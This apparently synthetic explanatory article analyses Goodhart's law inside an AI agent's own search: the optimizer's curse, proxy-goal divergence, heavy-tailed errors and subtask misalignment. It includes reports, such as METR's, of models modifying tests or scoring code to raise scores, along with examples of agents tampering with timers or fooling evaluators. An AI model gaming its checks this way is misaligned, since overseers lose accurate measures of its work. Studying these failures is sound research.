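# Goodhart's law inside an agent's own search: how internal value estimates depart from the designer's goal

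## What the search optimises, and what its designer wanted

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was discussing monetary policy in the 1970s. Artificial intelligence researchers now also use the term when a computer system optimises a number that stands in for its designer's goal and, past some point, the number keeps rising without further progress towards the goal.

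The number a system optimises often comes from outside it, as with a game score or a human judge's rating. An agent that directs its own search also produces such numbers itself. It assigns each state, plan or piece of work a *value estimate*, a figure for how good that option is, and tries the option with the highest estimate. The estimate is a *proxy*, or computable stand-in, for the *intended goal*. The intended goal is what the designer wanted the system to achieve, whether or not anyone wrote it down. An agent that searches hard on its own estimates is therefore optimising a proxy, so Goodhart's law can apply inside it even when nobody outside is trying to game anything.

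### The search loop

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that most optimisation is a variant on one scheme, in which the optimiser uses a function to score a space of options and chooses one with a high score. A self-directed search repeats this process. The agent proposes options, estimates their value, pursues the one it rates highest and updates its estimates from what happened.

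Suppose a company tells an agent to speed up a slow program. The agent lists possible edits, such as storing results that the program repeatedly computes, spreading the work over several processor cores, or rewriting one routine. It estimates how much time each edit would save, makes the most promising one, times the program, and adjusts its estimates for the next round.

The agent estimates the value of most edits because timing them all would take too long. If one careful measurement takes ten minutes, a thousand candidate edits take about a week. The agent therefore measures only a few edits, which it chooses using its estimates. These might come from a hand-written formula, a trained neural network, or a language model's written judgement that one plan looks better than another. The differences don't matter much here, because in each case the estimates steer the search and the agent measures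 only options with high estimates.

### Three places where a gap can open

The company wants its program to do the same job in less time, on its customers' data, and to remain something its engineers can maintain. A machine can't check that directly, so an engineer writes down an objective: minimise the running time on a benchmark, provided that a set of tests still passes. This objective differs from the company's goal. An edit that recognises the benchmark's inputs and returns stored answers scores very well on the objective but is worthless to the company. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student getting good marks by copying homework.

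METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave agents programming tasks like the one in this example. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. METR counted six such hacks in 24 runs of a task named "Optimize a Kernel" (a kernel is a small, heavily used piece of code). *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports similar behaviour on GSO, a benchmark of realistic code-speedup problems, where leading models exploited the evaluation system when they failed to improve the code.

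Even if the engineer writes a perfect benchmark, the agent's value estimates can still differ from the objective. The agent learned those estimates from earlier work. If the programs it worked on spent most of their time waiting for the disk, it will rate any edit that cuts disk reads very highly, even on a program that hardly uses the disk. Better tests and a better benchmark don't fix this, because the error is in the agent's prediction of the benchmark result.

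The agent's measure of success on a *subtask*, a part of the job with its own standard of success, can also diverge from its value estimate for the whole job. For example, the agent might try to speed up the parser, the component that reads the input file, and judge its progress by the parser's running time alone. It could then reduce that time by leaving half the parser's work for a later stage, without making the whole program any faster.

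Existing accounts divide the problem more coarsely. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* similarly distinguishes an ideal specification (the designer's wishes, perfectly described), a design specification (the stated objective) and a revealed specification (the objective an observer could recover from the agent's behaviour). Both schemes go directly from the stated objective to behaviour. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it leaves out the parts of a self-directed agent that guide its actions. An observer who sees only a useless edit can't tell whether the benchmark rewarded it, the agent misjudged it, or a subtask required it, and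 each fault needs a different fix.

### Three meanings of drift

People often use the word "drift" for three processes that lead an agent of this sort away from its goal. They have little in common besides that outcome.

An agent's search can depart from its designer's goal without any change in the agent. Suppose an agent stores the objective "reduce the running time" and estimates the value of a thousand possible edits. A month later the objective is the same, and the estimates may be too. But some estimates are too high and others too low, and an edit with an inflated estimate is more likely to reach the top of the list than an equally good edit with a lower one. Choosing from the top of the list therefore favours overestimated edits, an effect that decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. An auditor who compared the agent's stored goal before and after would find no difference and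 might wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

Learning can also reinforce a wrong estimate. Normally the update step reduces overestimates. If the agent tries an edit and sees only a small saving, it lowers its estimate for edits of that type. This correction fails if the edit corrupts the measurement. If an edit accidentally breaks the timer, so that every run appears to take no time, the agent records an enormous success, raises its estimate for similar edits and proposes more of them in the next round. Demski and Garrabrant, drawing on work by Everitt and colleagues, call such states "self-aggrandizing", because the feedback about the state's value comes from the state itself. The alternative is to decouple the feedback from the state, for example by using a clock on another machine that the edit can't affect.

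Underestimates persist because the agent never tries an edit it wrongly rates as useless, so it never gets a measurement that would correct the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem in their discussion of how agents reason about actions they don't take: marking an action as bad can remove the feedback that would show it to be good. So even with an accurate timer, the loop corrects its errors unevenly.

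In the remaining sense, the agent keeps pursuing a subtask that no longer serves the whole task. Every estimate may have been right when the agent made it. Suppose the program takes 100 seconds, 60 of them in the parser. Halving the parser's time would save 30 seconds, so the agent sensibly makes that a subtask. Meanwhile, another edit stores the parsed files for reuse, and the parser's share drops to 2 seconds out of 42. Halving it would now save only one second, but the agent may spend days trying if nothing ties the subtask back to the total running time.

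It helps to distinguish these problems because fixing one can leave the others in place. For instance, if a designer freezes the agent's estimates, the agent can't learn new errors, but the search will still select options that the frozen estimates overvalue.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's observation was about central banks, many of which began to set monetary targets in the early 1970s. They chose a measure of the money supply and aimed to hold its growth to a set rate, expecting this to control inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's first-person account, describes how each country naturally chose the measure that had until then shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and a property boom and bust could explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst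 for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the original paper, describes an approach that Britain's monetary authorities adopted in 1971 and the trouble they had operating it. He presented the paper in Sydney in July 1975, at a conference whose proceedings were published the following year, and a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies it as the first reference to the law. In its 1975 form, the law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The best-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

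In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also notes that it is related to the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that a change of policy alters the behaviour of the people subject to it, so that relationships observed under the old policy are a poor guide to the new one. This raises a doubt about applying the law to an agent's own search, because a list of candidate edits does not respond to targets as banks and borrowers do.

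Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, partly answer the doubt by separating four mechanisms, only one of which needs a second party. They concede that their categories don't match what Goodhart and his contemporaries originally discussed. In their set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can't act on it directly, so it admits only states of the world whose proxy value M is at or above a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse. If the states are candidate edits and M is the agent's value estimate, the regulator's selection is very nearly the choosing step of the search loop.

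*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest case. Suppose M = G + noise, where the noise is normally distributed. An edit with a very high M probably has both a high G and a lot of favourable noise, so its true value tends to fall short of its estimate. For example, the agent might estimate that its top edit will save 30 per cent when it actually saves 18. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly benign, because in this simple model a higher estimate still means a better edit on average. The agent was right to choose the edit and only overestimated the gain.

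In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the search into situations where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. First, the learned relationship may have been too simple all along. An agent that has seen programs run on one to eight processor cores may have fitted a straight line in which speed rises with the number of cores, because the time spent coordinating them was too small to notice in that range. The line predicts a very fast program on 500 cores, but coordination could cancel the gain. Second, the relationship may have been right where the agent learned it but different elsewhere. Keeping more data in memory speeds up a program until the memory is full, when the machine starts moving data to disk and the program becomes very slow. In both cases, the agent can do worse by searching harder, and moderate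 searching may not reveal the problem beforehand.

*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention, not just selection among existing options. For example, short source files may have tended to go with fast programs in the agent's experience, because careful programmers produce both. An agent choosing between two finished programs could make good use of that correlation, but if it shortens a file by deleting the comments, its estimate improves while the program's speed stays the same. In the crudest form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the regulator sets the measure directly and changes nothing else, as in their example of a teacher who changes the marks.

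They add in a footnote that this example is a causal case only if the teacher is the regulator. If someone else sets the teacher's targets, the example belongs to their last category. The same distinction applies to an agent that rewrites its timer. Relative to its own search, the agent has intervened on a proxy and lost the goal, but from the company's point of view it is a second party that has gamed the company's measure.

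That last category is *adversarial* Goodhart, in which an agent with different goals causes the collapse. Of the four, it is the closest to the banks and borrowers of 1975. One familiar form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Inside an agent, the natural example is delegation. The main agent hands the parser to a helper program and credits the helper according to its reported savings. If the helper can learn, it may learn which reports earn credit. Demski and Garrabrant argue that no one even needs to build the helper on purpose, since a large and rich enough space of options is bound to include some that implement adversarial strategies. The worry is an ordinary one for helpers that somebody built, but for adversaries that a search finds by accident it rests on an argument about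 what rich spaces contain, and it is unclear how rich a space has to be.

Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that the four tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. If so, an agent that behaves well when it compares ten edits may not have searched hard enough to run into the rest. They offer this as a rough generalisation, without measurements, and it surely has exceptions, because how much searching it takes to find a bad option depends on where the bad options are. If the timer is an editable file in the same folder as the program, an agent could come across it on its first attempt.

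## Formal results: choosing by an imperfect estimate

An agent can overestimate the saving from the edit it chooses even when its estimates have no overall bias. Suppose its estimate M for each edit equals the true saving G plus an error, and the errors average zero. If edits were picked without regard to M, the estimates would be right on average. But the agent picks from the edits with the highest M, which favours edits with errors that make the estimate too high.

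### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced this effect as the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The chosen edit has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the best edit, the one with the highest true saving. The best edit's estimate equals its true saving on average, because the errors average zero, and its true saving is at least as large as the chosen edit's. The chosen edit's estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as its own true saving. It is strictly higher on average if errors sometimes lift another edit's estimate above the best edit's. The average gap is called the *expected disappointment*.

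*Optimizer's curse*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

The calculation works for any number of options. If Φ(x) is the chance that one such error lies below x, the chance that all n errors do is Φ(x)ⁿ, and the mean of that distribution is the expected disappointment. It is 0.56 for 2 options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, and it grows slowly enough that a million options bring it only to about 4.9. If every edit in a list of 1,000 truly saves 10 seconds, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the agent's top estimate will average about 16.5 seconds.

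When the options' true values are further apart, a chooser picks the best one more often and its expected disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values Δ apart, but a mistake in the simulation made their disappointment figures too small. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figures. At Δ = 1, the chooser finds the best option 73 per cent of the time and has an expected disappointment of 0.54, where the original paper gave 0.22. At Δ = 2, it finds the best option 92 per cent of the time and has an expected disappointment of 0.21. An agent can therefore usually choose the best option and still overestimate how well its choices will turn out.

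Specialists often overlook the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from the past decade of *Management Science*, where Smith and Winkler had published their warning. All but two estimated a policy's benefit from a fitted model. This method is known to give inflated figures because of the winner's curse, a closely related effect best known from auctions.

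### Correcting the forecast

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with prior knowledge. Suppose the true savings of edits follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the estimates have normal errors with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the expected true saving of an edit with estimate M is

m + k(M − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Since k lies between 0 and 1, the correction pulls every estimate towards the average. If edits save 10 seconds on average and both standard deviations are 2 seconds, k is one half, and an estimate of 18 seconds becomes a forecast of 14 seconds. If all edits have the same true value, τ and k are both zero, and the forecast is 10 seconds for every edit, whatever its estimate.

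The corrected forecast is free of the curse if the prior and the variances are right. It already uses all the information the estimates contain about the errors, and the agent chooses by the estimates alone, so knowing that an edit won gives no further reason to lower the forecast.

If the noise is the same for every edit, however, the correction doesn't change which edit the agent chooses. With one m and one k for the whole list, the edit with the highest estimate also has the highest forecast. The correction only lowers the predicted saving, which helps a company decide whether the work is worth paying for.

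The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an Arbital wiki article on a term coined by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with ten actions. Five gain $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Anyone who takes the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about nine times in ten.

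An agent that knows which estimates are noisy can use a smaller k for them. In the programming example, with the same prior, suppose one edit has an estimate of 14 seconds with an error of about 1 second, and another has an estimate of 18 seconds with an error of about 4 seconds. The corrected forecasts are 13.2 and 11.6 seconds, so the agent should prefer the first edit, even though its original estimate is lower.

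### Goodhart's curse

The correction requires a prior, and it isn't obvious where an agent should get one. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post that explains the correction, raised this problem. Yudkowsky also objects that even if the prior and the variances are nearly right, a search over a very wide space of options will tend to find the places where they are wrong.

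An agent can lose most of the benefit of searching by misjudging the noise in one estimate in a hundred. Suppose it compares 1,000 edits, with the same prior as before, and assumes an error of 2 seconds for each. For ten of them, perhaps those that use an unfamiliar library, the true error is 10 seconds, but the agent corrects their estimates like the rest. Among the other 990 edits, the highest forecast is about 14.6 seconds, and that forecast is sound. Among the ten, the highest forecast is usually greater, around 18 seconds. The agent therefore tends to choose one of the ten, which on average saves less than 11 seconds.

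Yudkowsky uses *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. An optimizer that pursues a proxy for someone's values tends to find options that the proxy overrates, even without ill intent. Arbital distinguishes the agent's current estimate, the formal target its designers gave it, and what the designers value. As the agent learns, its estimate should approach the target, but this does not close any gap between the target and the designers' values. More timing runs would teach the programming agent to predict the benchmark better, including the high score it could get by returning stored answers.

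According to the article, a wide search can avoid the curse if the estimates are very precise, if the best options lead by more than the uncertainty, or if most of the error is common to all options and so doesn't affect their order. The article also says that nobody had yet convincingly written down the exact conditions for the curse. It cites a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant in which the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, so picking the option with the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high value of the goal.

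### When more selection helps, and when it harms

Later work has made progress on those conditions by studying the *tail* of the error, or how quickly extreme errors become rare. Adult height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. City size has a heavy tail, since a few cities are thousands of times larger than a typical town.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a simple model in which the proxy M equals the goal G plus an independent error. They keep only the options with the highest M and track the correlation between M and G among them as that top fraction shrinks. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation falls to zero, making further selection useless, and strong Goodhart if it turns negative, making further selection harmful.

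To see why the tail matters, suppose true values lie between 0 and 1 and an option passes only if its proxy exceeds some high threshold. An option worth 1 can pass with an error one unit smaller than an option worth 0 needs. How much this head start helps depends on the error:

- With normal errors, the head start helps more as the threshold rises, because very large errors become rare so quickly. The options that pass are increasingly the good ones, and harder selection remains useful.
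- With exponential errors, each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor. The head start then gives the same advantage at every high threshold, so harder selection stops improving G but doesn't reduce it.
- With power-law errors, the head start becomes negligible. If the chance of an error above x falls as x to the power −2.5, then at a threshold of 100 an option worth 1 is only about 2.5 per cent more likely to pass than an option worth 0. Good and bad options pass almost equally often.

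In the power-law case, G therefore rises under moderate selection and then drops back to the level of a random choice. The correlation between proxy and goal within the top fraction can fall as low as −0.5.

If the goal has a power-law tail too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is sufficiently heavier than the error's, the top options are excellent and the correlation approaches 1. When the error's tail is heavier, harm eventually sets in, but it may take very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, harm appeared only when they selected roughly the top one in four million options, so a test on a few thousand options would not have revealed it.

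As long as the error is independent of the goal, selection can't leave the agent worse off on average than picking at random, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of passing as a worse one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case without independence. The error still averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, but its tail is heaviest where G is most negative, so the expected value of G falls without limit as selection tightens. Independence is also doubtful for the programming agent, because an edit that breaks the timer both harms the program and can make the apparent saving enormous.

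El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from their power-law results. If the ordinary correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too strict for normal errors, where harder selection never lowers the expected value of G.

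El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how strongly its users become attached to what they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The highest true satisfaction score was 56,539, but the algorithm that scored highest on the designers' measure, at 61,099, had a true score of only 986. They don't offer this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that one wrong parameter can be enough to make the algorithm with the highest measure a poor choice.

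Researchers have measured the tails for large language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a reward model on people's judgements and then trains the language model to score highly on it. To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors, developers commonly penalize its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much its distribution of outputs has changed.

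*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) contains a proof that if the reward's errors have light tails, loosening this penalty lets the optimal model reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors have heavy tails, some models get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. A model can do this by behaving like the original nearly all the time and, very rarely, producing an output that the reward model hugely overrates. The rare output barely affects the KL divergence but can raise the average reward without limit. When Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models, the results were consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward might differ, since heavy tails are common in real applications.

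### A proxy that leaves something out

Omissions can cause problems even without noise. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a proxy that perfectly measures everything it includes but leaves out some of what people care about. For example, a benchmark might measure a program's speed exactly but ignore how easy its code is to read.

Their model describes the world by a list of attributes. True utility is continuous and strictly increasing in all of them. Resources are finite, and every attribute uses some, so past a certain point the optimiser can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute has a lower bound. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, but it omits at least one. The optimiser eventually brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, or increases it forever if there is no maximum.

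Under these assumptions, if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included one, and raise the proxy further. For instance, if the programming agent's objective omits readability, and the agent can save even a microsecond by making the code harder to read, it will keep doing so until readability reaches its lower bound.

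The gain in speed might be worth this loss, but the main theorem gives a condition under which it can't be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the set of states that resources permit, ignoring the lower bounds, and that have at least a given level of true utility. They require this set to be *compact* for every level of utility. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the given level. If the condition holds, optimising any such proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute has a sufficiently low lower bound. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee.

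Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls below its starting value. The same eventually happens when the proxy is any other pair of attributes.

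They also show two ways to avoid the loss within the model. The optimiser can hold the omitted attributes fixed, or people can keep replacing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. Combining the two leads to the best possible state. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

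Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition. He takes a world with two features, happiness and beauty, where true utility is their sum and the proxy counts only happiness. Neither feature can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2^happiness + 2^beauty at or below 20. Maximising the proxy gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. True utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why the proxy does harm in only one. The theorem concerns what would happen if beauty could fall far enough, which the lower bound prevents here.

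In another respect the condition is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Neth takes the same example and squeezes utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness now fails, yet maximising the proxy leads to the same poor state.

He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state with the highest feasible true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start. Actual Balance gives the right answer in both cases of the example, holding from the starting point of 3 and 3 but not from 2 and 2.

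These conditions also require weaker assumptions about true utility. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which are better than others, so neither needs exact amounts of value. However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If the optimiser will minimise an omitted feature, and minimising it would be worse than the present, it follows almost immediately that the optimiser will make things worse. Actual Balance is still useful because an engineer can check whether it holds in a particular case. For example, if completely unreadable code would be worse for the company than its current slow program, an agent that can keep trading readability for speed will eventually do more harm than good.

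### What an agent gains from knowing about Goodhart's law

Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* shows that knowing its proxy is imperfect may not change an agent's behaviour. Let G = M + W, where G is the true goal, M is the proxy and W is the difference between them. The agent knows M and has a probability distribution over possible W. If that distribution is symmetric, so that each possible W is as likely as its opposite, then W averages zero for every plan, and the plan with the highest expected G is the one with the highest M. As with the equal-noise correction, accounting for the uncertainty does not change which plan the agent chooses.

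Suppose the agent can leave the program alone, tidy it up, or rewrite it completely, and these plans have proxy values of 0, 5, and 10. The true value of the rewrite is equally likely to be 20 higher or 20 lower than its proxy value, and the errors for the other plans average zero. The rewrite has the highest expected value, so the agent chooses it.

Armstrong points out that people who invoke Goodhart's law usually expect not only that the proxy has errors, but that maximising it will be worse than some default, such as doing nothing. In the example, this rules out the case where the rewrite is 20 better than it looks, so its expected value drops from 10 to −10 and the agent tidies the program instead. In general, W must fall by more than M rises between the default plan and the proxy-maximising plan. A more capable agent can push M higher, which makes this constraint stronger.

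He supports the asymmetry with the example of a nail factory that counts straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails. An agent that maximised the count would produce vast amounts of metal and few nails. If the error had the opposite sign, the true goal would be twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Nobody would want that goal, though it is well defined, so it makes little sense to treat the two errors as equally likely.

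A commenter on the post doubts that the extra knowledge helps much. It tells the agent something about the plan with the highest proxy value, but little about other plans if W could be almost any function. The programming agent could choose a slightly different rewrite with a proxy value of 9.9 and run into the same problem. Armstrong himself says that the agent would need other information to arrive at a good goal. An agent with some idea of which features of a plan make its estimate unreliable could also reject the second rewrite, but its designer would have to supply that idea or let the agent learn it from its failures.

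### Applying the theorems to a real agent

All of these results depend on assumptions about the error, the available options or the resources. Applying them to a given agent requires checking those assumptions, and the tail of the error distribution is especially hard to check. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can determine in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm, that the harmful case is plausibly the default, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. They are right about prediction when only a correlation is known, since a normal error and a power-law error can give the same correlation. Their claim about the default is weaker, because the theorems don't establish how common each kind of tail is, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light tails.

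The disappointment of 3.24 for 1,000 options assumes 1,000 independent errors. If an agent's list contains a hundred minor variants of each of ten ideas, and the agent misjudges all the variants of an idea by the same amount, there are only ten independent errors and the figure is about 1.54. A language model that proposes edits and also judges them could easily produce such a list. Shared errors reduce the optimizer's curse, but a mistake about one idea then affects a hundred edits, and looking at more variants won't reveal it.

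Many of the theorems also concern a limit, in which the selected fraction shrinks to nothing or the optimiser runs forever. An agent that makes fifty edits and stops may never get near that limit. Neth notes that the model he studies doesn't determine how quickly the harm arrives without further assumptions about the optimiser's path. Real agents can also take measurements while they search. If the programming agent accurately times its twenty most promising edits and keeps the fastest, most of the inflation in its forecast disappears, at least on the benchmark.

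In the models of selection, the optimiser picks from a fixed distribution of options. A self-directed agent that builds new edits from those it has already selected changes that distribution as it goes, and perhaps the errors too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its environment could produce heavy-tailed errors. They call this suggestion somewhat speculative, and add that the error and the goal are probably not independent in such a setting, in which case their main theorems don't apply.

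## Arguments about subtasks: how a local goal departs from the whole

Suppose the slow program has five components, and the agent has thought of ten edits for each. There are 100,000 ways to choose one edit per component. At ten minutes per measurement, timing every combination would take nearly two years, but timing the fifty edits separately would take a little over eight hours. An agent with limited time will therefore treat each component as a subtask, choose the best edit for it, and combine the five choices.

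This shortcut is safe if the best edit for one component doesn't depend on what the agent does to the others. Otherwise, the agent can do well on every subtask but badly on the whole task.

### Subsystem alignment

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside the world it acts on is smaller than that world, so it can't store a detailed model of everything. Splitting a task into subgoals may be its only efficient way to find a solution. They use the term *subsystem alignment* for the problem of keeping the agent's parts from working against each other.

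Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that builds houses. It shouldn't start a sub-agent whose only goal is to build stairs, since nothing in that goal would keep a staircase out of the living room. Giving the sub-agent the whole goal of building a good house doesn't help either, because the agent would then contain a second house builder and be no closer to having stairs. The subgoal has to be smaller than the main goal and still depend on it in the right way, and they leave open how to arrange this.

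A subsystem that can't pursue the whole goal directly has to work towards some sign of success instead. "Embedded Agency" describes the difficulty as getting a subsystem to do a job rather than convince the wider system that it is doing the job. The paper illustrates this with a deliberately crude agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses them to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may find that fooling the first is the easiest way to get a good verdict. The paper concedes that it isn't realistic to treat the two parts as separate agents with their own goals.

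A commenter on *Subsystem Alignment*, the LessWrong version of this argument, gives a more practical example of the conflict between learning and acting. A self-driving car may lack data on how badly it would injure a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour, but it should not hit one to collect that data.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a design should have *robustness to relative scale*, meaning that it doesn't rely on its parts being about equally powerful. For example, if an agent uses one model to propose edits and another to check them, the checker may catch every misleading edit from a weak proposer but miss those from a stronger one. Upgrading only the proposer could then make the whole agent worse.

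They are more optimistic about subgoals that the agent sets explicitly than about optimisers that it finds by searching, which they call *mesa-optimizers*. A search for something that makes good pizza might find an optimiser whose goal is to knead dough, because kneading dough led to good pizza in every case the search checked. The designer can at least read an explicit subgoal and change it. They suggest that aligning such subgoals might not be very difficult, but it isn't automatic, even for a robot with only two subtasks.

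### A room with two exits

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Dietterich, in *MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2000), describes a method in which a programmer divides the task into a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each one. The method splits the value of calling subtask a during a parent task i, starting from state s, into two terms:

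Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

V is the reward the agent expects while carrying out the subtask. C, the completion function, is the reward it expects afterwards while finishing the parent task. In Dietterich's taxi example, the agent loses 2 points fetching a nearby passenger, then loses 8 and gains 20 delivering the passenger. For the fetching subtask, V is therefore −2 and C is 12, so the total is 10.

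The parent task uses C to choose between subtasks, but a subtask chooses its own steps without C. It counts only the rewards until it ends, plus any *pseudo-reward*, a bonus or penalty that the programmer attaches to different ways of ending.

Dietterich distinguishes two standards. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of all policies that fit the hierarchy. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

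To show the difference, he puts a robot in the left of two rooms and a goal in the right one. Two doors connect the rooms. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower door. The robot can move north, south or east, and it loses one point for each move. The programmer defines two subtasks. Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room, and GotoGoal ends when it reaches the goal. Both doors have a pseudo-reward of zero.

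Exit sends the robot to the nearest door. Suppose the robot stands two moves from the lower door and four from the upper door. It leaves by the lower door and needs eight moves in total, when six would have been enough. The robot takes the shortest route within each subtask, so the policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. The loss comes entirely from how the programmer divided the task and defined success for Exit, since the example has no noise and no part of the robot has a hidden aim.

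Dietterich's remedy is for the programmer to set the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower door, so that Exit chooses the door that is best for the whole journey. But these numbers depend on the rest of the task, so somebody has to work them out. One algorithm he discusses, by Dean and Lin, starts with guesses and improves them by solving the whole hierarchy repeatedly. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it may be no faster than solving the undivided problem. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions a compromise, in which the designer gives a subtask only the relevant facts about its context, such as the robot's destination. In *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes instead use a form of pricing in which the parent task rewards its subtasks for ending in more useful states.

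Wrong pseudo-rewards can be much worse than none. Suppose the square beside the upper door carries a penalty of L points, and the programmer sets a pseudo-reward of −10L for leaving by the lower door. The robot will leave by the upper door and lose L points, although it could have avoided that penalty by making a few extra moves. The loss has no upper limit, because L can be any size.

Dietterich found in his experiments that such mistakes are easy to make. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer lets the right-hand subtask end when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever, completing each subtask every time.

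He still prefers recursive optimality for his method. A subtask that ignores its context is easier to learn, and the agent can reuse it in other tasks. The robot would lose much of this advantage if it had to relearn how to leave a room for every destination.

### Choosing the best option for every subtask

The robot knew the exact penalty for every move. If an agent has only noisy estimates, splitting the task also inflates its forecast for the whole plan.

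Suppose a plan has five subtasks with ten options each. All the options for a subtask are equally good, and the agent's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate for each subtask, it overestimates each pick by about 1.54 on average, and the whole plan by about 7.7. If it draws up ten such plans, each with its own subtasks and options, and picks the one with the highest total, it overestimates that plan by about 9.7.

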